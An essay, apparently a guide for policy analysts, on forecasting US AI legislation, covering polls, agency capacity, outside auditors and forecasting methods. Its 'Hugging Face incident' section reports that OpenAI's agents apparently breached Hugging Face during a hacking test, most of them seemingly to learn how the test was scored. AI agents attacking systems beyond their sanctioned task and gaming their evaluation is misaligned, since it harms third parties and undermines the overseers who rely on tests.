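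In October, 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). That put AI eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and 40 points behind the economy. The figure was 54 percent among voters backing Democratic candidates and 34 percent among those backing Republicans. This gap hurts the FRONTIER Act's chances because overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators, whose voters care less about AI.

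### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that organised business tends to win on issues that voters ignore. He studied hostile takeover rules in Europe and Japan and found that managers mostly got what they wanted, whichever party governed. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians gained little by mastering it and relied on the managers' expertise. Much of the rule-making also took place in informal committees where business was strong. Executive pay, by contrast, angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to defy the managers.

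Expertise and private access count for less when an issue attracts intense public attention, as happened with data centres in 2026. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes candidates in both parties rushing to distance themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted for years. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending.

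But the public can follow one part of an issue closely and ignore another. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found the state still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott still lost in November. Similarly, voters may push Congress to do something about AI, but hardly any of them will follow how the Commerce Department defines an adequate audit, and on Culpepper's account, companies should do best on questions like this.

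### Reading a poll about AI

The most demanding test of salience is an open-ended question. Every month the polling firm Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. Gallup (2026) interviewed roughly 1,200 adults between July 1 and 19, and fewer than 0.5 percent gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows the category reaching 1 percent only once between January and July, in April.

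Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country understates concern about AI. Gallup may count a worker who fears losing her job to AI under unemployment, and someone who blames data centres for his electricity bill under the cost of living. People can also care a lot about a problem they wouldn't name first.

Agree-or-disagree questions err in the other direction, by overstating how much people care. People can agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up, and some agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out. Pew's format falls somewhere between the two, since respondents rate each issue separately and can call all 16 very important.

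Small changes in wording also matter. Fortune (2025) cites a September 2025 poll in which 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby, while *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten oppose one. Opinion probably hardened between the two polls, but people who wouldn't welcome a data centre include those who don't care either way. When Pew Research Center asked voters about leaders who support local data centres, 31 percent chose "neither like nor dislike", including 42 percent of Republican supporters.

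An analyst should also check who published the poll. Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), which appears on the website of the Alliance for American Manufacturing, found that 73 percent of voters think data centre projects should maximise job growth by using American-made materials. Morning Consult is an established pollster and openly describes its sample of 1,800 voters. But the statement combines jobs and American materials, which are both popular, and mentions no cost. The result therefore suits the Alliance but is weak evidence of what voters would give up.

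The trend through 2025 and 2026 is hard to establish because few pollsters repeated the same question. Gallup did repeat its open question, and the answers barely changed in 2026. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) says opinion on data centres shifted from cautiously optimistic to largely negative over electricity rates, water and jobs. After the November 2025 elections, Fortune noted that no exit poll could yet show whether voters had data centres in mind, but a year later exit pollsters were asking about them nationwide.

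### An experiment with forced choices

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made respondents choose between proposals so that they could not simply agree with all of them. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

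The proposals differed in three features. They aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote technological innovation, either government or technology firms made the rules, and the rules applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, a computer combines the features at random so that researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

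A proposal's purpose mattered most to respondents, who chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (about 56 percent versus 44 percent). Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not decide the choice. If safety proposals won a share *p* of the remaining pairs, then

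0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56

and *p* is about 61 percent. That is a clear majority, but nearly two in five choices still went to the innovation proposal.

Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety and preferred government rules to company rules, but had no clear preference between national and international ones. Across the seven countries, left-right ideology did not affect support for regulation. If that holds in the United States, the 20-point gap between the parties in Pew's survey may reflect a difference in how much people care about AI more than in what they want done. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others. Most legislators belong to that group, so they may underestimate their voters' preference for safety.

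None of the proposals came with a drawback, such as higher bills or a delayed product. Respondents also had to pick one even if they had never thought about AI rules, so the experiment can't measure how much the issue matters to them. Lundgren and Tallberg acknowledge that they measured opinion only once, and they did so seven months before the Hugging Face breach.

### What the exit polls measured

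In the NBC News exit poll of November 2026, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. These add up to the widely reported 56 percent. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says that figure covers "AI and data centers", so anyone who cites it should first find the exact question. The poll also found that two-thirds of voters expect AI to do society more harm than good.

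Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters, about a quarter called AI a crucial factor, while about nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major. A voter can name several major factors, so AI could be one for most people and still decide few votes.

The answers below all come from Americans in the second half of 2026.

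| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, July | Under 0.5% named technology |
| Was AI a crucial factor in your vote? | AP Voter Poll, November | About 25% |
| Is AI very important to your vote? | Pew Research Center, October | 44% |
| Were data centres a crucial or major factor? | NBC exit poll, November | 56% |
| Will AI do more harm than good? | NBC exit poll, November | About 67% |

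The "crucial" figures of about a quarter are probably the most useful for predicting how a legislator will vote, though an advocate will be tempted to quote the bottom of the table and a lobbyist the top. Even the "crucial" figures are rough, because exit polls have margins of error and pollsters adjust the early numbers to match the final results (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*).

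Concern over data centres also does not necessarily lead to support for frontier safety rules. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities, its researchers report in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Asked why in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. A senator can address most of these complaints without requiring model audits, by making data centres pay for their own power and water.

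The local ballot measures are better evidence of salience because people cast votes. The Free Press Journal cites a count of 41 measures to restrict data centres in ten states, of which voters rejected only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. But these votes took place where residents were already fighting over construction, and none concerned how a company tests its models.

Worries about electricity bills also don't reliably help one party. In New Jersey's 2025 race for governor, voters who called electricity a major problem favoured the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, who lost, according to CBS News (2025). The 2026 survey did find that opponents of data centres leaned Democratic even after its researchers controlled for party and ideology. But this is a correlation, and voters who dislike Trump may have turned against data centres because he promotes them.

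Some opposition to data centres may, however, reflect concern about AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. Politicians may also act on a mandate whether or not voters meant to give one. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar calling the results an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval over AI, and a Republican lobbyist saying that the message about beating China "did not resonate". If enough members of Congress read the election this way, an AI safety bill could benefit from anger about electricity.

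### The Hugging Face incident

The July breach of Hugging Face, an AI platform, was more relevant to frontier safety than any data centre is. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

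Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that raises an issue's salience. To judge what such an event changed, an analyst has to ask which later developments would have happened anyway. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had already published their draft in June, so the bill's introduction on July 23 was not clearly a response. Two later actions clearly were: Representative Suhas Subramanyam's push to add language on containing AI systems, and Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI. Neither had changed any law by early December.

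The evidence linking other developments to the breach is weaker. The new House AI caucus plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction, and Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting. Both fit what happened in July, but Lau and colleagues don't attribute either to the breach, and there had been an election in between. OpenAI's September call for mandatory rules is easier to connect to the breach.

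The polls show no comparable change. Gallup finished its July interviews the day before OpenAI identified its agents, so they serve as a baseline, and technology still didn't rise above 1 percent in later months. A rise from almost nobody to 1 percent would be only about 12 people in a sample of 1,200, so the poll could have missed a small effect, but not a large one. Pew's report compares several issues with 2022, but not AI. NDTV Profit attributes the year's growing unease to both the data centre backlash and a series of AI-enabled hacks, and no poll separates the two. The breach seems to have influenced a few legislators and one company much more than the public.

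### How quickly attention fades

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, demands a solution, learns what it would cost, and gradually loses interest. Gallup's 2026 figures show something like this for the war with Iran, which began in February. The share naming war in the Middle East as the top problem rose from under 0.5 percent in February to 8 percent in April, then fell to 3 percent by July. Yet *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the war among voters' three leading priorities in late October. People had mostly stopped mentioning the war unprompted, but they still called it important when pollsters asked about it.

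A bill can fail despite intense public attention and overwhelming support. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls, about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers. Four months after the shooting, a bipartisan proposal for such checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. By the following autumn, the share of Americans who told Gallup they wanted stricter gun laws had dropped from 58 to 49 percent.

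Congress did act after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in December 2001. The House passed a bill the following April, but the Senate's stricter version moved slowly until June, when the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed a huge fraud. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about five weeks later. The second scandal came when Congress already had a bill ready, and the equivalent for AI would be another serious incident while Trahan's bill is waiting for a vote. Without one, the July breach will probably add little to the bill's chances in 2027.

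## Checking whether an agency can and will carry out the rule

If Congress passes Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act in 2027 and Trump signs it, very little will change at any AI company that day, because the Commerce Department will first have to set up an office, hire people and write rules. A jobs programme in Oakland, California, is the classic cautionary example for this stage.

### Multiplying the approvals

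In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, set out to create jobs for Oakland's long-term unemployed. Hardly anyone opposed the programme, yet most of its money was still unspent three years later. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1973) counted about 70 separate approvals that the programme needed from federal and local bodies, and put much of the blame for the delay on that number.

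If a programme needs *n* independent approvals, each with probability *p*, the chance of getting all of them is *p*ⁿ. This falls surprisingly fast.

| Chance of each approval | Approvals at which success falls below one half | Success after 11 approvals | Success after 70 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 9% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 31% | 0.06% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 57% | 2.8% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 90% | 49% |

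The FRONTIER Act would need about 11 steps to succeed after enactment. Congress would have to fund the new office, the Senate would presumably have to confirm its head, and the head would have to recruit staff. Each of the three sets of rules would have to pass White House review and survive in court, which adds six more steps. Enough auditors would have to qualify for licences, and developers would have to give them real access. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of all 11 succeeding would be only 31 percent.

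That is probably too pessimistic. The political scientist Elinor Bowen later relaxed the assumption that the approvals are independent, and pointed to ways officials improve their odds. The simplest is to try again. If each approval has an 80 percent chance and officials get two independent attempts at it, the chance of getting that approval rises to 96 percent, and the chance of getting all 11 rises from 9 to 64 percent. Officials can also bundle approvals. If each approval has a 90 percent chance, issuing the three sets of rules as one would cut the 11 approvals to seven and raise the chance of getting them all from 31 to 48 percent, though a single large rule may be easier to attack in court.

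Approvals also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the White House is equally likely to support the law or resist it, and each approval has a 98 percent chance with its support and a 60 percent chance with its resistance. Each approval then has a 79 percent chance on average, and if the 11 approvals were independent, all of them would succeed only 7 percent of the time. Because they all depend on the White House, the actual chance is 40 percent, nearly all of it from the case in which the White House supports the law. An analyst who finds such a common cause should estimate its probability first.

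In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) tested the original model and concluded that its apparent proof depends on its assumptions and that the probabilities have no empirical basis. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the weakest steps than for producing a number. Repeated attempts also take time, so an agency that loses in court and rewrites its rule may eventually succeed but miss the forecast's deadline.

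### What agencies stand to gain or lose

An agency that could enforce a rule may still choose not to. Its leaders want a bigger budget, and some work is easier to justify to Congress than other work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that export enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. An office that works to prevent AI accidents has no comparable figure, because nobody can count how many it prevented.

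Agencies also protect their jurisdiction and reputations. Officials will be blamed for approving a model that later causes a disaster, but usually not for delaying a harmless one by two months. A licensing office is therefore likely to be slow, unless the president wants quick releases and its officials fear him more than a disaster. Political appointees generally owe their jobs to the president's programme, so they may enforce a law he dislikes as weakly as the courts allow.

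The agency may also depend on the companies it regulates for technical knowledge. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, revives the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He adds that procedural requirements have made rulemaking so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly rely on guidance and informal enforcement instead. If he is right, the Commerce Department is unlikely to finish three technical rules in 180 days. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to general law and the courts. That conclusion doesn't follow from his diagnosis, because a judge hearing a case about a rogue AI agent would need much the same expertise.

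### A checklist

An analyst can put the same questions to any agency.

| Item | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can the agency compel a company to act, or only ask? |
| Staff | How many people can do this particular work, and who leads them? |
| Money | What has the legislature appropriated, as opposed to authorised? |
| Technical access | Can staff test the model and read internal records without the developer's consent? |
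| Deadlines | What has to be ready first, and who produces it? |
| Enforcement record | Has the agency penalised a powerful company before? |
| Losers | Which unit loses staff, influence or friendly relations with industry if the rule works? |

People tend to forget the last item. When a department both promotes and regulates an industry, the regulators' success makes the promoters' work harder, and both groups report to the same secretary.

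### CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, has good staff but does badly on most of the other items. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but bills introduced before the change use the old name. The office tests unreleased models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others under voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it is thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to it.

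Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the total nearer $15 million because it includes half of a two-year federal technology loan. It also says the British equivalent has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British one. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, and they differ because Transformer counts the loan.

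The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, MeriTalk reported. But an authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees decide how much money an agency gets. H.R. 9363, a separate bill to establish CAISI in law, provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will need closer to $100 million. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI needed. Transformer gives a different reason, a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. A forecaster should therefore plan on $10 million to $20 million a year until an appropriations bill sets a different amount.

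More money would help with recruiting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to serve "tours of duty", which is realistic. However, people who expect to return to an AI company may hesitate to antagonise one.

More money wouldn't fix CAISI's troubled relations with the White House. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes an October plan to move three senior CAISI officials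 to the White House, which a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or mute CAISI's findings to please industry, while others thought being closer to Trump could bring it influence and money.

Transformer's account of the government's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models supports the critics, at least on CAISI's influence. CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the tests seem to have had little effect on it. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that CAISI will keep testing models, but much less confident that a bad result will stop a release.

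### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, enforces export controls, including those on AI chips. Unlike CAISI, it has binding powers and a record of using them. Its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. But these totals depend heavily on a few cases. One recent settlement, with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, was for $252 million.

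The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could pursue. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that the administration asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, compared with $235 million the year before, and for 1,077 positions, including nearly 290 more enforcement agents. It puts the enforcement share at about $255 million, but Mondaq's report on Kessler's testimony gives $301 million, so anyone quoting the figure should check the budget documents.

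Congress seems willing to pay for most of this. On November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a bill that would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bill would cover 83 percent of the increase the administration wanted. But it is still only a committee bill, and new agents need months of training before they can run a case.

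The money would mostly go to enforcement rather than licensing. The budget request includes engineers to strengthen licence reviews, but Mondaq found nothing in it about reducing the backlog of applications, so reviews could become stricter without becoming faster. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill that would reform licensing and set up technical advisory committees. Powers (2026) notes in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, that the department is also engaging less with industry, which makes it harder for honest companies to comply. Meanwhile, the bureau has opened 12 tariff investigations since January 2025 and wants $19.8 million for 40 analysts to work on tariffs, almost twice CAISI's yearly appropriation.

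Enforcement depends on more than staff numbers. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its export blacklist only on November 23, 2026, after a scandal over Megaspeed's ties to Nvidia's chief executive. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and a transfer to prosecutors can be a sign that a case is serious. But the delay came while the department was also approving chip sales to China, which is a reason to doubt that 290 more agents would have changed the outcome.

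### The EU AI Office and national authorities

The European Union's AI Act splits enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities handle most "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices.

Before the high-risk rules could work, European standards bodies had to turn the law's general requirements into technical standards that companies could follow, and governments had to name and staff authorities. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. The main high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone them. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the duties were due to start,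 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's AI Act originally required companies to meet most of its high-risk duties from August 2026. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2023 that the EU would enact the law would still have been wrong to expect its high-risk rules to bind companies by August 2026. Missing technical standards may not have been the only reason for the delay, since companies had also lobbied for one.

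The rules for general-purpose models moved much closer to schedule. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers could follow a code of practice, which came out about ten weeks late, instead of waiting for formal standards, and the rules had one enforcer instead of 27 sets of national authorities. This fits the joint-approval calculation, although two sets of rules are too few to prove it. The calculation would mislead if it assumed that the law works only when all 27 countries have a working authority. If each has a 90 percent chance of having one, the chance that all do is 6 percent, but the law can still do a lot of good if 20 of them enforce it.

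The AI Office's main constraint is probably staffing. The Commission planned in 2024 for more than 140 staff and reported more than 125 in 2025, but those figures include staff who promote European AI research and business. Officials who want European developers to grow may not welcome a strict reading of the rules. The office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how it will treat a large developer that resists.

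### Handing the work to outside auditors

A legislature can avoid building a large agency by requiring developers to hire outside auditors, as Illinois's frontier law does. Broadband Breakfast reported that the June draft in the House would have required the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to records, staff and systems. The developers would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations. The FRONTIER Act goes further, with continuous assessment of the very largest companies.

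This solves the pay problem because developers fund the auditors, who can offer salaries that a federal agency can't. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea, argues that competing verifiers can also improve their methods without waiting for Congress. It adds that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice.

To revoke a licence for bad work, though, the government has to recognise bad work. Someone in the licensing office must understand the tests well enough to have run them, so the office needs the same kind of experts that CAISI struggles to hire, but fewer of them. It may also have more organisations to check, for example if six developers are large enough to need an auditor and ten firms apply to audit them. Licensing auditors saves the government work only if checking an auditor, perhaps by repeating a sample of its tests, takes much less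 effort than testing a model.

There is also no settled standard for checking auditors. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods assess only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a huge mistake along the way.

The number of auditors needed is small. If six developers each had two audits a year, and each audit took ten people three months, the work would fill 30 full-time jobs. It is harder to find 30 people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them, since many of the best candidates have worked for one of those companies or would like to. At present, developers can also limit what an outside evaluator sees, or drop the evaluator.

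Accounting had a similar problem before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from selling Enron consulting as from auditing it, and it approved accounts that hid the company's debts. The act created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board spends several hundred million dollars a year, and accounting had established standards and a large profession long before the board existed. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act's audits would come too late unless developers keep records as events happen and the verifiers are truly independent.

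Outside audits move much of the capacity problem to whoever certifies the auditors. The accounting board gets most of its money from a levy on public companies, so it doesn't have to seek appropriations each year. Congress could copy that for AI, but the summary of the July bill mentions no levy. The White House may prefer to let the industry certify itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's new AI task force, may allow developers to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. Such a body could have money and experts within months, but it would answer to the companies whose auditors it approved. Audits are more likely to work if Trahan's bill funds an independent certifier, and less likely if certification goes to an office with CAISI's present budget or to the developers.

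## Combining the evidence into a probability

The analyst in Washington now has a base rate, a list of people who can block a federal law, and a rough idea of what companies, voters and agencies want. Formal methods exist for turning this evidence into the single probability her employer needs, but their estimates for the same bill can be as far apart as 5 percent and 56 percent.

A simple transparency bill, for example, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a federal agency, but would not require audits or licences. The question is whether the United States will have enacted the publication and reporting requirements, in this bill or any other, by January 3, 2029. All the inputs used in this example are illustrative.

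### Scoring the actors

In 1972 the policy analyst Arnold Meltsner proposed starting with a list of the actors, their motives, the resources each can use, and the settings where decisions happen. Underdal (1991) uses a similar list and counts skill as a resource.

*Political analysis through the Prince system* (Coplin and O'Leary, 1983) teaches a way to turn an inventory of actors into a probability. The analyst gives each actor a position from −5 (firmly against) to +5 (firmly for), and scores its power and its priority (how much it cares) from 1 to 5. She then multiplies the three numbers for each actor. The estimated probability of success is the supporters' share of all the points, ignoring minus signs. Coplin and O'Leary's *A systematic approach to political risk analysis for extractive industries* (1983) recommends the system to mining companies worried about foreign governments, as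 an improvement on "seat-of-the-pants judgments and old-boy networks".

| Actor | Position | Power | Priority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Democratic leaders | +4 | 4 | 3 | +48 |
| Senate Democrats | +3 | 4 | 3 | +36 |
| Senate Republicans | −2 | 4 | 2 | −16 |
| White House | −3 | 5 | 3 | −45 |
| Frontier developers | +2 | 3 | 4 | +24 |
| Technology investors | −4 | 3 | 4 | −48 |
| AI safety groups | +5 | 1 | 5 | +25 |
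| Unions | +2 | 2 | 1 | +4 |

Supporters have 137 points and opponents 109, so the estimate is 137 / 246, or 56 percent.

That is far too high, because PRINCE lets support in one place make up for opposition in another. If the White House opposed the bill as strongly as the scale allows, its score would be −125, and the estimate would still be 42 percent. But the president would veto the bill. Even if all 56 Democrats in the new Senate voted to override the veto, supporters would need 11 Republicans to reach the required 67 votes.

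New York's plan to charge drivers for entering lower Manhattan failed this way in 2008. According to *The Political Analyst's Toolbox*, voters favoured it by about two to one, and a broad coalition of businesses and environmentalists backed it. But the plan needed state legislation, and Assembly Speaker Sheldon Silver refused to allow a vote. A PRINCE table would probably have rated the plan likely to pass.

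The score is better as a measure of the balance of pressure, and advocates can use it to decide where to focus their efforts. If Senate Democrats raised the bill's priority from 3 to 5, the supporters' share would rise to 60 percent without anyone changing sides.

### Forecasting the compromise

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses almost the same inputs, but to predict where on a scale a negotiation will end. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reprint one of his examples, in which ten European governments disagree about how soon emission standards should apply to medium-sized cars. Each government has a position in years, a capability (its share of influence) and a salience from 0 to 100. A government's weight is its capability times its salience.

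Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg want 4 years and have a combined weight of 24.8. Belgium, Greece and Ireland want 7 years and have 9.3. Britain, France and Italy want 10 years and have 33.6. The weighted median, the position with no more than half the weight on either side, is 7 years, and the weighted average is 7.4. An expert could easily misjudge Britain's salience by five points, and raising it from 90 to 95 would move the median to 10 years while barely changing the average.

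The model then simulates rounds of bargaining, in which each actor decides whether to press each of the others to adopt its position. For actor A, the expected value of challenging actor B is

*S* × [*P* × *U*(win) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(lose)] + (1 − *S*) × *U*(win)

where *S* is B's salience, which serves as the chance that B resists, and *P* is A's chance of winning if B does, which depends on how much support each can expect from others. A goes ahead if this is more than it expects from leaving B alone. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and leaving B alone 0, and that *P* is 0.4. If B's salience is 0.9, a challenge is worth −0.08 and A holds back. If it is 0.3, a challenge is worth 0.64, so A challenges B even though it would probably lose a real fight. Actors who give way move, and the rounds continue until the issue settles.

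The model is famous for a claim by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, that it is right 90 percent of the time. Feder told the Hoover Institution that the agency had tested it on "scores of issues" before the events happened. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, puts the number of cases above 1,700, but concedes that most of the assessments don't specify how accuracy was measured. Green, a critic, pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that in the same study the model predicted the exact outcome about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and was right when the two disagreed.

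It did much worse on decisions of the European Union. Christopher Achen found that an average of governments' positions, weighted by influence and salience, predicted those decisions at least as well as any of the more complex models in the comparison. Bueno de Mesquita expects his models to struggle where the same people bargain repeatedly and trade votes, which members of Congress do. His newer model, in which actors are also unsure how tough their opponents are, beat its rivals in most of his own tests on the European data.

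Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. Because Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the code, Scholz and colleagues had to reconstruct the original model from decades of papers, some of which contain errors. They reproduced his published results, but they note that he has never described how he gets the inputs from experts. For the transparency bill, an analyst could use the weighted average to guess how strict a compromise would be, but would still need to estimate the chance that Congress enacts it.

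### Asking a panel or a market

Dror designed three forecasting schemes around the Delphi method, in which experts make repeated estimates. The schemes cover different time spans, probabilities and combinations of conditions. For the transparency bill, a panel of ten former congressional staffers could estimate the chance of enactment by 2029, then estimate it again assuming that Trump endorses the bill, or that a serious AI accident occurs.

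The analyst should look at the spread of answers as well as the average. A panel of ten averages 14 percent whether everyone says 14 or eight people say 5 and two say 50. In the second case, the two may know something that the others don't, and the organiser should find out what before a second round moves their estimates towards the group's. If the panellists all read the same newsletters, their agreement is little stronger evidence than one opinion.

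In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 15 cents implies a chance of roughly 15 percent. Traders lose money when they are wrong, unlike most lobbyists and sponsors. But few people trade on obscure bills, and contracts on unlikely, distant events tend to be overpriced. Suppose a contract that expires in two years costs 6 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 2 percent. Betting against the event costs 94 cents and brings an expected profit of 4 cents, or about 2 percent a year. She might earn more from a savings account, so she doesn't make the bet that would help lower the price.

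### Multiplying the steps

An analyst can also follow the bill from hearing to signature and estimate each step on the assumption that all earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A House committee holds a hearing | 80% | 80% |
| The committee approves the bill | 70% | 56% |
| The House passes it | 70% | 39% |
| The Senate passes it | 35% | 14% |
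| Both chambers agree on one text | 80% | 11% |
| The president signs it | 50% | 5.5% |

The result is 5.5 percent, a tenth of the PRINCE estimate. Both calculations assume the same friendly House, difficult Senate and doubtful president, but in the chain, strong support in the House doesn't improve the bill's chances with the president.

The chain can also give too low a probability, because it covers only a stand-alone bill and the question allows any bill. To correct for this, the analyst adds the chance that the stand-alone bill fails and the text becomes law inside a larger one. With the 10 percent placeholder for amendments to the defence bill, the total is 0.055 + 0.945 × 0.10, or about 15 percent.

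### Checking against the base rate

The analyst can compare these numbers with how often past bills became law. Of the House bills introduced in 2023 and 2024, 1.7 percent did. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) checked federal bills from six Congresses, starting in 2015 and including the unfinished current one. It classed 558 as related to AI, and 14 of those, or 2.5 percent, became law. The chain's 5.5 percent is about twice the rate for AI bills, which seems reasonable for a bill that starts with support from the majority party in both chambers.

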